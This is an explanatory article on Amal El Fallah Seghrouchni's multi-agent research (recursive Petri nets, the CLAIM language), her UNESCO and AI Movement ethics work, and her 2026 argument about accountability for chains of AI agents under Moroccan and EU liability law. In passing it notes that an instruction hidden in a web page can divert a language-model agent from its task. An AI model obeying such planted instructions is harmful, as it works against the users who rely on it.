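# Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni's career and views on AI ethics and governance

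## Who is Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni and what did she research?

Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni is a Moroccan computer scientist who spent most of her career in Paris, where she studied multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs that act in a shared environment. She was Morocco's minister for digital transition from October 2024 to October 2026. Before that, she ran AI Movement, a Moroccan centre for artificial intelligence, and sat on COMEST, the expert commission that advises UNESCO on the ethics of science and technology.

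El Fallah Seghrouchni earned her doctorate in computer science at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris in 1991. In 2000 Paris 13 University awarded her the *habilitation*, the French qualification to supervise doctoral research, according to womentech.eu's profile *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*. She became a full professor at Sorbonne University and did her research at LIP6, the computer science laboratory that the university shares with the French research agency CNRS. She set up a multi-agent group there in 2006 and led it for 15 years. According to Abu Dhabi University's *H.E. Mrs. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*, she has supervised 35 doctorates and has more than 200 publications.

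El Fallah Seghrouchni was local chair of the field's main meeting, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), when it was held in Paris in 2014 and drew more than 800 participants. The official AAMAS (2020) list of organisers has her as general chair with Gita Sukthankar of the University of Central Florida. The 2020 conference was planned for Auckland but moved online.

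From 2009 to 2015 she was also an outside collaborator of Thales Airborne Systems, part of the French defence and electronics group Thales. She later held the Thales chair on hybrid AI for cognitive radars at Sorbonne University Abu Dhabi. Hybrid AI combines models learned from data with explicit rules and reasoning, and a cognitive radar adjusts what it transmits in response to what it has just picked up. Ludovic Grivault, whom LIP6 lists among her doctoral students, had already written a related thesis in 2018 on a multi-agent design for aircraft sensors. Faouzi (2024) reported in *Morocco's AI Trailblazer* that she was still the chair's principal investigator when she entered government.

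King Mohammed VI appointed her Minister Delegate to the Head of Government in charge of Digital Transition and Administrative Reform on 23 October 2024. A Minister Delegate holds a portfolio under another member of the government. Her term ended when a new government took office on 16 October 2026. *King Mohammed VI Chairs Appointment Ceremony of New Moroccan Cabinet* (Al Mouahidi, 2026) lists Ahmed Rahhou as her successor. She handed the ministry to him on 19 October, according to Hespress' *رحو يتولى قيادة وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

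### Agents and the problem of coordination

In her field, an agent is a program that perceives its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues goals with some independence. For example, a program given the goal of keeping a building patrolled is an agent if it works out its own route, while payroll software is not, because its programmers fixed every step in advance. In a multi-agent system, several agents act in the same environment and have to coordinate, cooperate or compete.

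Coordinating agents is hard because often no single controller can see everything and give orders. The agents may run on different machines or belong to different owners, and a single controller would become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. It would also have to deal with a huge number of joint states, since ten agents with ten possible states each have ten billion. So each agent acts on what it has sensed itself and on messages from others, which may be out of date by the time they arrive. An agent also cannot force another to carry out its requests.

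Patrolling, a problem she published on for years, is a simple example of this difficulty. Several agents move among a set of places and try to leave none unvisited for long. Each agent has a record of its own visits but not of the others', so it must estimate how long each place has gone unvisited. Two agents with different estimates may both head for the same place while another is neglected. *EL FALLAH SEGHROUCHNI Amal*, her profile at Sorbonne's AI centre, SCAI, lists a 2018 paper with Mehdi Othmani-Guibourg and Jean-Loup Farges on strategies that use such estimates.

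The same difficulty is harder to handle when agents plan ahead, because plans that are each sound can fail together. *Multi-Agent Planning*, a 2012 chapter she wrote with her doctoral student Adnan Hashmi, describes how agents must plan their own actions and fit those plans to everyone else's. To fit their plans together, agents need a way to write them down precisely enough to compare them, and a procedure for settling any conflicts they find. She had proposed her own way of writing plans down in the mid-1990s.

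### Plans as recursive Petri nets

At a workshop in Oxford in 1995, El Fallah Seghrouchni and the computer scientist Serge Haddad presented a formal model for coordinating plans. They presented a recursive version at a conference in Kyoto in December 1996. They built on the Petri net, a diagram with exact rules that engineers use to describe processes in which several things happen at once.

A Petri net has places, transitions and tokens. A place, drawn as a circle, stands for a condition or a stock, such as "the crane is free". Tokens sit in places, and a token in that circle means that the crane is indeed free. A transition, drawn as a bar, stands for an action, and arrows link it to the places it draws on and the places it fills. It can fire only if every input place holds enough tokens. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the output places. If M(p) is the number of tokens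 in place p, and a transition t takes Pre(p,t) tokens from p and puts Post(p,t) back, then t can fire when M(p) ≥ Pre(p,t) for every place, and afterwards

M′(p) = M(p) − Pre(p,t) + Post(p,t).

The state of the system is the full list of token counts, called the marking. Two transitions that draw on different tokens can fire in either order or at the same time, so the net is a natural notation for activities that run in parallel.

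Ordinary Petri nets describe a plan at one level of detail, but people rarely plan that way. A site manager writes "place the beam" and leaves the steps for later. In a recursive Petri net, some transitions are elementary and behave as above, while others are abstract. When an abstract transition fires, it takes its input tokens but does not yet deliver its output. It opens a new plan with its own tokens, which start from a marking attached to that transition. The new plan runs alongside the old one and may open further plans. Once it reaches one of its final markings, it can close, along with any plans still running beneath it. The output tokens appear in the parent plan only after it closes. This is like a procedure call that runs in parallel with its caller. An agent can start to act on the top level of a plan before it has settled the details further down, and El Fallah Seghrouchni and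 Haddad used this to interleave planning with execution.

To reconcile the plans of several agents, they relied on operations that turn one net into another: abstraction, which hides detail, refinement, which brings it back, and merging, which joins two nets into one. A small example shows the last two at work. Robots A and B share a building site with one crane. A's plan contains the abstract step "place the beam", and B's contains "unload the truck". At this level the plans have nothing in common and look compatible. Now refine both steps. A's subplan has four places: a0 (A is waiting), a1 (A is using the crane), a2 (A has finished) and r (the crane is free). It has two transitions:

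- take_A: a0 + r → a1
- release_A: a1 → a2 + r

B's subplan has the same shape, with b0, b1, b2 and its own copy of r. Each plan works when run alone because the crane is free when it is needed. Merging the plans joins the two copies of r into one place with one token, so the combined net starts with a token in each of a0, b0 and r. If take_A fires first, it uses the token in r, and take_B cannot fire until release_A returns it. The sum a1 + b1 + r starts at 1, and none of the four transitions changes it. This proves, without simulating any runs, that the two robots can never hold the crane at the same time.

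The merged net does not determine which robot goes first. If the truck has to leave by noon, the agents can add a place that release_B fills and take_A needs, so that B goes first. A second shared resource can cause a worse problem, deadlock. If both robots also need the only forklift, and A takes the crane first while B takes the forklift first, each may wait forever for what the other holds. In the net, this deadlock is a marking in which work remains but no transition can fire, and searching the markings will find it before either robot moves.

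Theorems, rather than field trials, established recursive Petri nets. In *Theoretical Aspects of Recursive Petri Nets*, Haddad and Poitrenaud (1999) compared the sequences of actions that different formalisms can generate. Ordinary Petri nets are good at counting, while context-free grammars, the rules behind nested brackets and most programming languages, are good at nesting. Recursive nets can generate every sequence that either of the two can, and some that neither can. An algorithm can still decide whether a recursive net will ever reach a given marking, though it may be very slow, because answering that question already takes an extreme amount of computation for ordinary nets.

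Another limit is that the abstract transition sets a subplan's starting marking, so the parent plan cannot pass down, say, the number of beams still to be placed. Two decades later, in *Dynamic Recursive Petri Nets* (2020), Haddad and Igor Khmelnitsky also counted the lack of more general features among the model's weaknesses. In the crane example, merging also works only if the robots disclose their plans in enough detail and agree that both copies of r mean the same crane. Agents with competing owners might refuse to disclose their plans, and agents from different makers might fail to agree on what r means.

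### CLAIM and SyMPA

Around 2003, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Alexandru Suna, whose doctorate she supervised, began working on how to program agents to carry out the plans that nets describe. They developed a language called CLAIM (Computational Language for Autonomous, Intelligent and Mobile agents) and software called SyMPA to run it. An early paper on CLAIM won the best paper award at the 2003 French-language multi-agent conference.

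The fullest account is *CLAIM and SyMPA*, a chapter by El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna in *Multi-Agent Programming* (2005). She edited the book with Rafael Bordini, Mehdi Dastani and Jürgen Dix. The book describes several agent languages under the same headings, from syntax to applications, so that developers can compare them. The same four editors published a second volume in 2009, this time with her name first.

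CLAIM combined the ability of existing agent languages to represent an agent's knowledge and goals with the mobility of the ambient calculus, a mathematical theory of programs that move from machine to machine. Agents written in the existing languages stayed on one machine, and programs in the ambient calculus had no knowledge or goals. Mobility was attractive at the time because sending a small program to a large store of data causes less network traffic than sending the data to the program.

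Every CLAIM agent sits inside a parent agent and can contain sub-agents, so a system forms a set of hierarchies spread over a network. In one of the test applications, an electronic market is an agent and its departments are sub-agents. When the market moves to another computer to look for customers, its departments move with it. Each agent also has a knowledge store, a list of goals, a message queue and a set of capabilities. A capability has up to four parts: a message that triggers it, a condition that must hold, the actions to carry out, and the effects these should have.

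These parts let an agent work forwards or backwards. Working forwards, it takes the next message from its queue, finds the capabilities that the message triggers, checks their conditions and runs them. Working backwards, it takes a goal and looks for a capability whose effects include it. If the condition for that capability does not hold, the agent makes the condition a new goal or sends a request to another agent that can bring it about. An agent can send a message to one agent, to every agent of a class or to all agents, and it does not wait for an answer. Some types of message are built in, such as a question about what another agent can do.

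For movement there are five commands. With "in" an agent enters a neighbour that has the same parent, with "out" it leaves its parent, and with "move" it goes straight to an agent elsewhere, possibly on another computer. "Open" dissolves the boundary of a sub-agent and "acid" dissolves the agent's own. In both cases the parent inherits the knowledge, capabilities, running processes and sub-agents of the agent that disappears, and can from then on do things it could not do before. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna gave each command a formal rule. For "in", let α and β both be sub-agents of π, and write S for an agent's set of sub-agents. If α executes in(β) and β grants permission, then

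S(π) becomes S(π) − {α}, S(β) becomes S(β) ∪ {α}, and α's parent becomes β.

They added the permission to the ambient calculus, which had let any program enter any neighbour. It is weak protection as it stands, because an agent grants entry unless its programmer has set it to refuse.

The rules also show the coordination problem. Suppose α is about to enter β just as β is about to leave π. If α moves first, it enters β, and β can still leave, taking α with it. If β moves first, the two are no longer neighbours, and α waits, perhaps forever, unable to carry out its remaining tasks. Both outcomes obey the rules. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna declined to call the second one a deadlock because β might return. That definition is defensible, but the user's agent still cannot continue its work in the meantime.

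SyMPA, written in the programming language Java, runs CLAIM agents on real machines. Each computer has a local system that compiles, hosts and displays agents, and a central system manages the whole platform. When an agent moves, the software saves its state, encrypts it, sends it across the network and resumes the agent's CLAIM processes where they stopped. But any Java routines the agent had called start again from the beginning.

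El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna used the language to rewrite standard examples from older agent languages and to build agents that search a network for information, a system that shifts computing tasks to less busy machines, a network of digital libraries, and a model of the coffee market in Veracruz, Mexico. Their worked example imitates a strategy game. A Creator agent sends a Seeker from site to site to count wood, stone and food. The Seeker then calls for a Woodcutter, a Miner and a Hunter, which travel to the site, collect their resource and bring it home. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna timed the gathering under several strategies but did not report the times.

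This was a laboratory-scale prototype. The researchers ran up to 30 agents on one computer, expecting to run more with the graphical displays switched off, and connected at most ten computers. The central system at first handled large numbers of messages poorly, and they were still considering a decentralised replacement. The trials show that people could write varied programs in CLAIM, but they are weak evidence for the chapter's conclusion that the applications proved the platform robust.

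The two had not finished verification, one of their three aims. They had the formal rules and the outline of a proof system, but were still working out whether that system was sound (proves only true statements) and complete (proves all of them). The rules also do not cover calls to Java routines or web services. In the game, the Seeker picks its next destination through such a call, so a proof about the CLAIM code would have left that decision out.

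Later work from the same circle identified other shortcomings in CLAIM. *A Planning Component for CLAIM Agents* adds a planner, which the original agents lacked, that breaks large tasks into smaller ones and keeps planning while the agent acts. In the slides for the paper *S-CLAIM*, Benea (2012) wrote that CLAIM's syntax was hard to follow, that it needed too much computing power, and that it could not run across a mix of different devices. Benea, El Fallah Seghrouchni and others designed S-CLAIM as a lighter successor for phones and sensors. In *S-CLAIM*, Baljak, Benea and colleagues demonstrated the language in a "smart room", whose devices respond to the people in it.

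### How these agents differ from agentic AI

Agentic AI usually refers to present-day systems, mostly built on language models, that carry out tasks in many steps, alone or in networks. They fit the old definition of an agent, but a language model acquires its abilities from training on very large amounts of data, and its developers find out much of what it can do by trying it. Programmers wrote every capability of a CLAIM agent, including any it absorbed from another agent through "open", and could read the code line by line.

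A CLAIM agent deletes any message that matches none of its capabilities and carries on unchanged. The older agents were predictable largely because they were narrow in this way. A language model, by contrast, produces some response to almost any text, so a single system can book travel, write software and summarise contracts without a separate routine for each, but an instruction hidden in a web page can also divert it from its task.

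Even predictable agents could cause harm. In 2006, El Fallah Seghrouchni published *Prevention of Harmful Behaviors within Cognitive and Autonomous Agents* with Caroline Chopinaud and Patrick Taillibert, and the three wrote several related papers on agents that control their own behaviour while they run. This work started from programs whose rules developers could inspect. Developers can still monitor what a language model does and restrict its tools, but they have no comparable list of rules to check beforehand.

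Coordination has changed less. Two language-model agents that edit the same file face much the same problem as the two robots with one crane, and a lock on the file serves the same purpose as the place r. The lock ensures that the agents take turns, but the second may still not notice what the first has changed, and the two edits may not make sense together.

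## What did she do on AI ethics at UNESCO and at AI Movement?

El Fallah Seghrouchni's papers on harmful behaviour dealt with what programmers can build into an agent. From 2020 she also worked on rules for people who build and use AI. She joined COMEST that March, and in 2022 she became the first head of AI Movement, which later came under UNESCO's auspices.

### COMEST

UNESCO set up COMEST in 1998, and its mandate includes detecting early signs of risk. Under UNESCO's *Statutes of the COMEST* (1998), the Director-General appoints 18 members after consulting national commissions and academies of science. Members come from fields such as engineering, law, philosophy and religion, and serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments. Each can serve at most two four-year terms. When Sorbonne University (2020) announced her appointment, it explained that another eleven people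 belong to the commission because of other posts they hold in international science.

The commission's influence depends on who takes up its reports. It meets in ordinary session every two years, and the Director-General draws up the agenda. After each session it sends a report and recommendations to the Director-General, who passes them to UNESCO's governing bodies. The statutes do not oblige those bodies, or any government, to act on them. In an evaluation of its own ethics programme, UNESCO (2017) also found that the working methods of its advisory bodies needed review.

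*Morocco's Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni Joins UNESCO Ethics Commission* (Hatim, 2020) lists her first term as 2020 to 2023. UNESCO's *Composition of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2024) lists her dates as 2020–2027, so UNESCO renewed her term. UNESCO published that list in August 2024, two months before she became a minister, so it does not show whether she kept her seat while in government.

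COMEST published its best-known study of AI, a preliminary study of its ethics, in 2019, before she joined. During her time, the commission worked on climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to limit warming, and produced a draft report dated August 2023. The Engineer reported UNESCO's warning that these technologies could worsen global inequalities because of their cost, and that they might have military uses. The draft's catalogue entry (UNESCO, 2023) lists only the commission as author, so it doesn't show what individual members contributed.

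### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's main text on AI, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, was largely the work of other people. UNESCO's member states asked for a draft at the General Conference in November 2019, and the Director-General gave the job to a separate group of 24 experts in March 2020. Its chair was Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who also sat on COMEST, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. Another Moroccan, Fatima Roumate of Mohammed V University in Rabat, was a member of the drafting group.

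The experts produced a first version within weeks and revised it after a public consultation. Governments then negotiated the text, and a seat on COMEST carried no vote at that stage. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes how they worked through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. Most governments wanted to keep a provision that AI systems should not have legal personality, while Japan argued against ruling it out. The General Conference adopted the final text on 23 November 2021.

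El Fallah Seghrouchni's connection to the Recommendation is that she relied on it. In industries.ma's *Interview with Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*, given two months before she became a minister, she called it one of the most ambitious frameworks in the field and pointed out that 193 states had adopted it. Three parts of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) matter most for the positions she took later:

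- **Human oversight.** Responsibility for an AI system should always fall on a person or an existing legal entity, such as a company. People may hand a task to the system, but they remain accountable for the result, and as a rule they should not leave life-and-death decisions to it.
- **Transparency.** People should know when an AI system has informed a decision about them. If the decision affects their rights, they should be able to learn the reasons and put their case to a member of staff who can correct it.
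- **Impact assessment.** Governments should set a procedure for working out whom a system might harm and how to prevent it. The procedure applies particularly to public authorities and should include outside review. Developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before they sell them.

Suppose a welfare office wants a program to flag suspicious claims. Before launch, the office would have to work out which claimants the program might wrongly flag, and test the program. A claimant whose payment stops would learn that a program had flagged the claim, see the reasons and be able to appeal to an official with the power to restore the money. If the flag was wrong, the office or its supplier would be accountable for the error.

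The office could argue that full disclosure would help fraudsters, because transparency under the text should be "appropriate to the context" and states may weigh it against privacy, safety and security. In the negotiations, Singapore raised a similar problem with the provision for sharing code or data when a system seriously threatens human rights. The text does not specify who should receive them, and Singapore feared for privacy, trade secrets and cybersecurity.

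Under the Recommendation, developers should also make sure that their algorithms are explainable. Its broad description of AI includes planning and knowledge representation, so it covers CLAIM agents as well as language models. Explainability is much harder to achieve for a language model, which lacks the readable rules of her own software.

### AI Movement

AI Movement opened in Rabat in 2022. It is legally an association affiliated to Mohammed VI Polytechnic University (UM6P), which was created by the foundation of OCP, Morocco's state-controlled phosphates group, according to Digital Africa. El Fallah Seghrouchni was its Executive President from the start. She later became Honorary President, and Btissam El Khamlichi, an AI professor at the centre, took over as general director, according to UM6P's *AI Mouvement Restructures Its Governance to Strengthen Ethical and Sustainable AI*.

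In the industries.ma interview, she listed seven pillars of the centre's work:

1. Research and development, with projects in fields such as agriculture, health and banking.
2. Training, from executive master's programmes to courses for children aged 8 to 14.
3. Innovation, meaning support for projects that could become start-ups.
4. Knowledge transfer, to familiarise the public with AI and help companies use it.
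5. Strategic studies of where AI is heading.
6. Field studies of what people need, particularly in Morocco and the rest of Africa.
7. Collaboration with partners at home and abroad.

Ethics is not a separate pillar of the centre's work. When the interviewer asked about it, she said she was particularly concerned about the manipulation of people's thinking and referred to the UNESCO framework. The centre's ethics work has mostly consisted of conferences, training and projects for groups that technology companies tend to neglect. For example, an early conference on AI ethics ended with prizes for a hackathon on women's empowerment. The centre also developed Tarjwomen, a tool that helps illiterate rural women understand documents.

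There are few published figures on AI Movement. UM6P says the centre has a staff of more than 30 AI specialists. In 2024 UNESCO and the centre set a goal of training 5,000 African civil servants in AI and digital transformation over three years, a large number for a centre of this size. El Fallah Seghrouchni described training as Morocco's main challenge in AI and said the country lacked senior specialists to mentor younger ones.

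UNESCO's General Conference made AI Movement a Category 2 centre on 14 November 2023. According to UM6P's *Le Centre international d'intelligence artificielle du Maroc « Ai Movement »* (2023), it was the first such centre for AI in Africa. Under the general terms in UNESCO's *Integrated Comprehensive Strategy for Category 2 Institutes and Centres* (2013), these centres are legally independent of UNESCO, which accepts no liability for them and does not pay their running costs. Each centre's governing body appoints the director and approves the budget. UNESCO has one full seat on that body and receives a report every two years. Under the 2013 terms, an agreement lasts at most six years before renewal, and either side can end it.

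In return, a centre may use UNESCO's name and logo under set conditions, and UNESCO may hire it to carry out parts of its programme. El Fallah Seghrouchni told the Moroccan news agency MAP, in remarks carried by Morocco World News, that she expected the status to make AI Movement more visible and attract investment and "top-tier talent". She also hoped for ties with other UNESCO centres. The status gave the centre no authority over anyone who builds or buys AI.

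### The Rabat forum and the case for an African voice

The centre's largest public event on AI governance was a forum that UM6P and UNESCO held in Salé, near Rabat, from 3 to 5 June 2024. China Daily (2024) reported participants from about 30 countries and regions, including about 15 in Africa, while UNESCO (2024) counted delegations from over 20 countries. UNESCO, the Moroccan government and AI Movement also signed the agreement that put the centre's new status into effect.

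At the closing ceremony, El Fallah Seghrouchni presented the Rabat Consensus, a declaration that participants approved by acclamation. Media Rights Agenda's *Africa Adopts Consensus on Artificial Intelligence for the Continent* summarises its three principles: a global and inclusive framework for governing AI, the use of AI in public services for the common good of Africans, and development based on ethics and human rights. Recommendations from the discussions included better infrastructure, larger datasets in African languages and measures to stop specialists from emigrating (UNESCO, 2024).

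These recommendations fit an argument El Fallah Seghrouchni made both in public and through the centre's work. A model learns from the data its developers collect, and they collect most where text and recordings are plentiful. A clinic's speech system might understand French well but struggle with Tamazight, which many rural Moroccans speak, or not understand it at all. Patients who speak only Tamazight would then get worse care, and a developer abroad might never notice. Datasets in African languages would help, but someone who knows the language and the clinic also has to test the system. That takes local specialists, whom she said Morocco lacked, and studies of local needs, which she had made one of the centre's pillars.

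El Fallah Seghrouchni was optimistic about what Africa could do with AI. At the forum she said that the continent "has many assets, starting with its demographics", and could use them to leap ahead economically. In slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, she quoted a line she credited to Albert Einstein, that how science is used "depends on the man, not the tool". The line fits badly with the case for African data, because a well-meaning nurse in that clinic would still have a tool that does not understand the patient.

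Taking part in writing the rules is a further step. According to the Recommendation's preamble, low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate", with the risk that others neglect their knowledge and values. The negotiations provide some evidence that participation changes the result. A paragraph on how people depend on one another drew on Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. When the United Kingdom asked where the idea came from, the rapporteur replied in a report with references to African philosophers, and the paragraph stayed in the text.

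It is less clear whether the Rabat Consensus amounts to an African position. It was adopted by acclamation, which leaves no record of who disagreed, and the forum brought together judges, artists and entrepreneurs as well as officials, so it could not commit their governments. Priorities also differ within Africa. In *Global Center on AI Governance's Emerging African Dialogues on AI and Development*, Selam Abdella compared the Consensus with a statement from an East African forum held in Nairobi three weeks later. The Rabat text concentrated on shared frameworks and a common voice abroad, while the Nairobi statement concentrated on detailed domestic measures, including funding, skills and AI's energy use. Abdella found the two complementary, though the Global Center's chief executive had taken part in the Rabat forum.

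### How much can voluntary rules restrain?

Neither the UNESCO Recommendation nor AI Movement can stop a ministry from buying a surveillance system or a company from selling one. The Recommendation says that AI systems should not be used for mass surveillance, but states apply it "on a voluntary basis" and face no penalty under the text for ignoring it. UNESCO's seat on AI Movement's governing body gives it some influence over the centre but none over the Moroccan state. The centre's researchers could criticise a government project, but their university was created by a state-controlled company's foundation and has close ties to the state.

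UNESCO has responded by helping governments put the Recommendation into practice. It offers a readiness assessment, which shows a country what laws and skills it lacks, and a method for ethical impact assessment. It also has a network of experts who give states tailored advice, as described in ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024). This support is useful to governments that want to follow the Recommendation but do not know how, but it does less to persuade unwilling ones. When Russia objected during the negotiations that evaluating states was not UNESCO's job, other states replied that UNESCO would work only with those that were interested.

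Morocco took an early interest in the Recommendation. Morocco World News (2022) reported that in March 2022 Ghita Mezzour, El Fallah Seghrouchni's predecessor as minister, announced a commission to draw up a roadmap for applying it.

Countries also agreed on strong wording more easily because the text was voluntary. Russia and Iran wanted a paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation. A large majority refused, partly because a non-binding text would leave each country's laws in place anyway. In a treaty, many more governments would probably have insisted on such exceptions.

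In the industries.ma interview, El Fallah Seghrouchni said that AI needed regulation and that Morocco had to comply with international standards, especially so that it could export its products. Foreign buyers can enforce standards in a way that UNESCO cannot, because a Moroccan firm that fails to meet their requirements loses the sale. But this pressure does not apply to a system that a Moroccan authority buys for use at home, such as the welfare office's fraud detector. Claimants affected by that system would need a domestic law and a court or regulator willing to apply it.

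## What does she say about the risks of AI and who should answer for harm?

In July 2026 El Fallah Seghrouchni argued that courts and regulators lacked the means to hold anyone to account for agentic AI. She was in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew representatives of more than 170 countries on 6 and 7 July, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Gouvernance de l'IA* (2026). On the second day she sat on a panel about human rights, accountability and justice, moderated by the former Canadian justice minister David Lametti. Her last answer was about networks of agents.

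She calls accountability in agentic systems "probably the most significant legal challenge this decade" in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, the fullest record of her remarks. The wording is approximate because she spoke in French and software transcribed the interpreter's English. Maroc.ma, the Moroccan government's portal, gives a more cautious version, "probably one of the biggest".

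### Why fault is hard to locate

She argued that when several AI agents each do part of a job on their own, no single human is directly behind the final decision. If the result is harmful, nobody knows which agent to hold responsible or how to divide responsibility among them. She compared this to three people who each do a little and together produce a bad result. A court would have to establish what each of them did and when. With agents, even the moment of the mistake is hard to find, because an early error may do its damage much later. The size of the models makes this worse, since they have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of readable rules.

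The comparison with A, B and C covers two situations. In one, a single agent errs and the others pass the error on, so the difficulty is finding the original mistake. Suppose three agents handle a widow's pension. The first reads her documents and records a monthly income of 30,000 dirhams instead of 3,000. The second correctly finds that 30,000 is above the limit, and the third correctly stops the payment.

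In the other situation, every agent follows its instructions but the combination still fails, just as the robots' plans each worked alone but clashed over the crane. For example, the second agent might suspend the file until the widow sends a new certificate, while the third closes any file that has been suspended for 30 days. If the office that issues certificates takes 40 days, the file closes before she can get one. If anyone is at fault, it is whoever combined the agents without checking how their rules would interact.

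To show the scale of the problem, she said that Morocco handles about 52 million administrative transactions a year, and that this volume makes it very hard to find the exact cause when something goes wrong. The UN transcript gives the figure as 52 million a day, which would be more than one per inhabitant. Maroc.ma and *Morocco Advances AI and Digital Partnerships in Geneva* (Manlaykhaaf, 2026) both give it as annual.

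A calculation, purely as an illustration, shows what this volume could mean. Assume that three agents handle every file in turn, that each is right 99.9% of the time, that their errors are independent and that any error spoils the file. The number of spoiled files per year is then

52,000,000 × (1 − 0.999³) ≈ 156,000,

or about 430 a day. With ten agents in the chain it would be about 518,000 a year. In all but about 156 of the 156,000 files, exactly one of the three agents has erred. So if errors really are independent, investigators would nearly always have to find one mistake and would hardly ever have to divide the blame between agents.

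Real agents may not err independently, because three agents built on the same language model might misread the same documents. If their errors coincided completely, only 52,000 files would be spoiled, but no agent would catch another's mistake, and the obvious explanation would be the model they share.

Agents do not handle all of Morocco's files today, either. In an interview with the Moroccan magazine Challenge, about a year and a half after the launch of the Digital Morocco 2030 strategy, El Fallah Seghrouchni said that only 22% of the country's nearly 3,000 administrative procedures were fully digital and 62% were not digital at all. The figure of 52 million transactions is best read as the scale at which agents might one day work, although a few popular online procedures could already account for many of them.

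### Her remedy

El Fallah Seghrouchni called for a new model of accountability based on what the interpreter called "unfolding", which means laying out an agentic system as a causal graph. Each node in the graph is a step, and arrows show which steps affect which. The graph would be non-deterministic, branching wherever an agent could act in more than one way. At each node, one could then ask which rights apply and where the law has a gap, since harm can arise in the gaps.

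In the widow's case, rules on the accuracy of personal data would apply at the node where the first agent records her income. She would have a right to be given reasons and to appeal at the node where the payment stops. If the second agent consulted a foreign company's agent, the graph might show a step for which no Moroccan rule determines who must answer.

Unfolding is also an established technique for Petri nets, the diagrams she worked on in the 1990s. It turns a net that can loop into a branching diagram that shows each firing of a transition separately, linked to the firings that made it possible. She did not mention Petri nets in Geneva, but the resemblance is close, and it points to a weakness in the proposal. Software can unfold a Petri net because the net has a fixed list of transitions. Agents built on language models have no such list, so a graph drawn before the system is deployed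 will leave out some of what they later do.

A graph drawn afterwards can at least be limited to what happened. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose one for use as evidence, which maps causal links among people, organisations and AI systems. Even then, an arrow from the first agent to the second shows only that the second used the first's output. To test whether the misread income caused the loss, an investigator could correct it and run the remaining steps again. If the pension is then paid, the error caused the loss. But a language model may respond differently to the same input, so the investigator would have to repeat the test many times and might end up with a probability. And if another agent would have stopped the pension anyway, for a separate mistaken reason, correcting either error alone would not restore it.

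She also proposed three obligations:

1. Structured documentation of the chain of agents in public services, which records what each agent does and when.
2. An identifiable human being in charge of every matter that affects people's rights.
3. A right to redress in good time, at a pace that matches the speed of AI systems.

An algorithm, she concluded, must "never be autonomous in regards to rights and the law".

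A ministry could meet all three without understanding how a language model works internally, which makes them more practical than the graph. The second is the easiest to meet on paper but not in practice. At five minutes a file, checking 52 million files would take about 4.3 million hours a year, the full-time work of some 2,700 people. One named official could answer for the system's design but could not vouch for each decision. Without the means to oversee the system properly, that official would mainly be someone to blame. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the same session that oversight must not be a rubber stamp, and that the person in charge needs the competence, time, independence and power to change or stop the system.

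### Compensation without finding the faulty agent

El Fallah Seghrouchni was right that it is hard to divide responsibility among agents, but victims often do not need anyone to do so. An agent has no money to pay damages, so a court has to decide which person or organisation pays. If one ministry runs all three agents, the widow need not know which of them misread her document. Article 79 of Morocco's 1913 Code of Obligations and Contracts makes the state liable for damage that the operation of its administrations directly causes. A judge from the Dominican Republic's Supreme Court made a similar point on El Fallah Seghrouchni's panel, saying that no public institution can justify a decision by claiming that the system told it to.

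The question is harder if the agents come from different companies. One answer is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was not careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies this to AI by expressly counting software and AI systems as products, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (2026). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will then be liable without fault for harm to people, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

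Even under strict liability, victims must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, the directive lets a court presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. This rule addresses much of El Fallah Seghrouchni's worry about billions of parameters, since a claimant does not have to explain what happened inside the model.

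The larger gap is that the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses of its AI agent, and the directive would not change that. It would not help the widow either, because her loss was financial. The directive also does not bind Moroccan authorities.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on civil liability for AI but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, leaving the EU without a general liability regime for AI. National judges are instead dividing liability case by case between the designers and users of AI systems, according to LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l'IA ?*.

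Joint liability is the other way to spare victims the search. If several companies are jointly liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company has to recover the others' shares. For more than a century, Article 100 of the same Moroccan code has covered a situation close to her example of A, B and C. It makes several people jointly liable when they must answer for a damage and it is impossible to tell which of them caused it, or in what proportion. To apply the article to her example, a court would first have to decide that the suppliers of all three agents must answer for the damage.

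Joint liability moves the dispute from the victim to the companies, but it can weaken a company's incentive to prevent harm and make careful companies pay for others' mistakes. Suppose a family wins 90,000 dirhams from the suppliers of three agents, and nobody can find the error, so each pays 30,000. The supplier of the first agent could have prevented the whole loss by spending 40,000 on better tests. That would have been worthwhile overall, but it would have saved the supplier only 30,000, so the supplier had a reason not to do it. The other two suppliers were careful but still pay for the first one's mistake. If one of the three goes bankrupt, the others may also have to cover its share.

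So the law can compensate people without solving the problem she described, but it cannot easily make the right company improve its agent, which may keep misreading documents. The strongest reason for the better tracing she demands is that it would help prevent further errors.

### What better records could do

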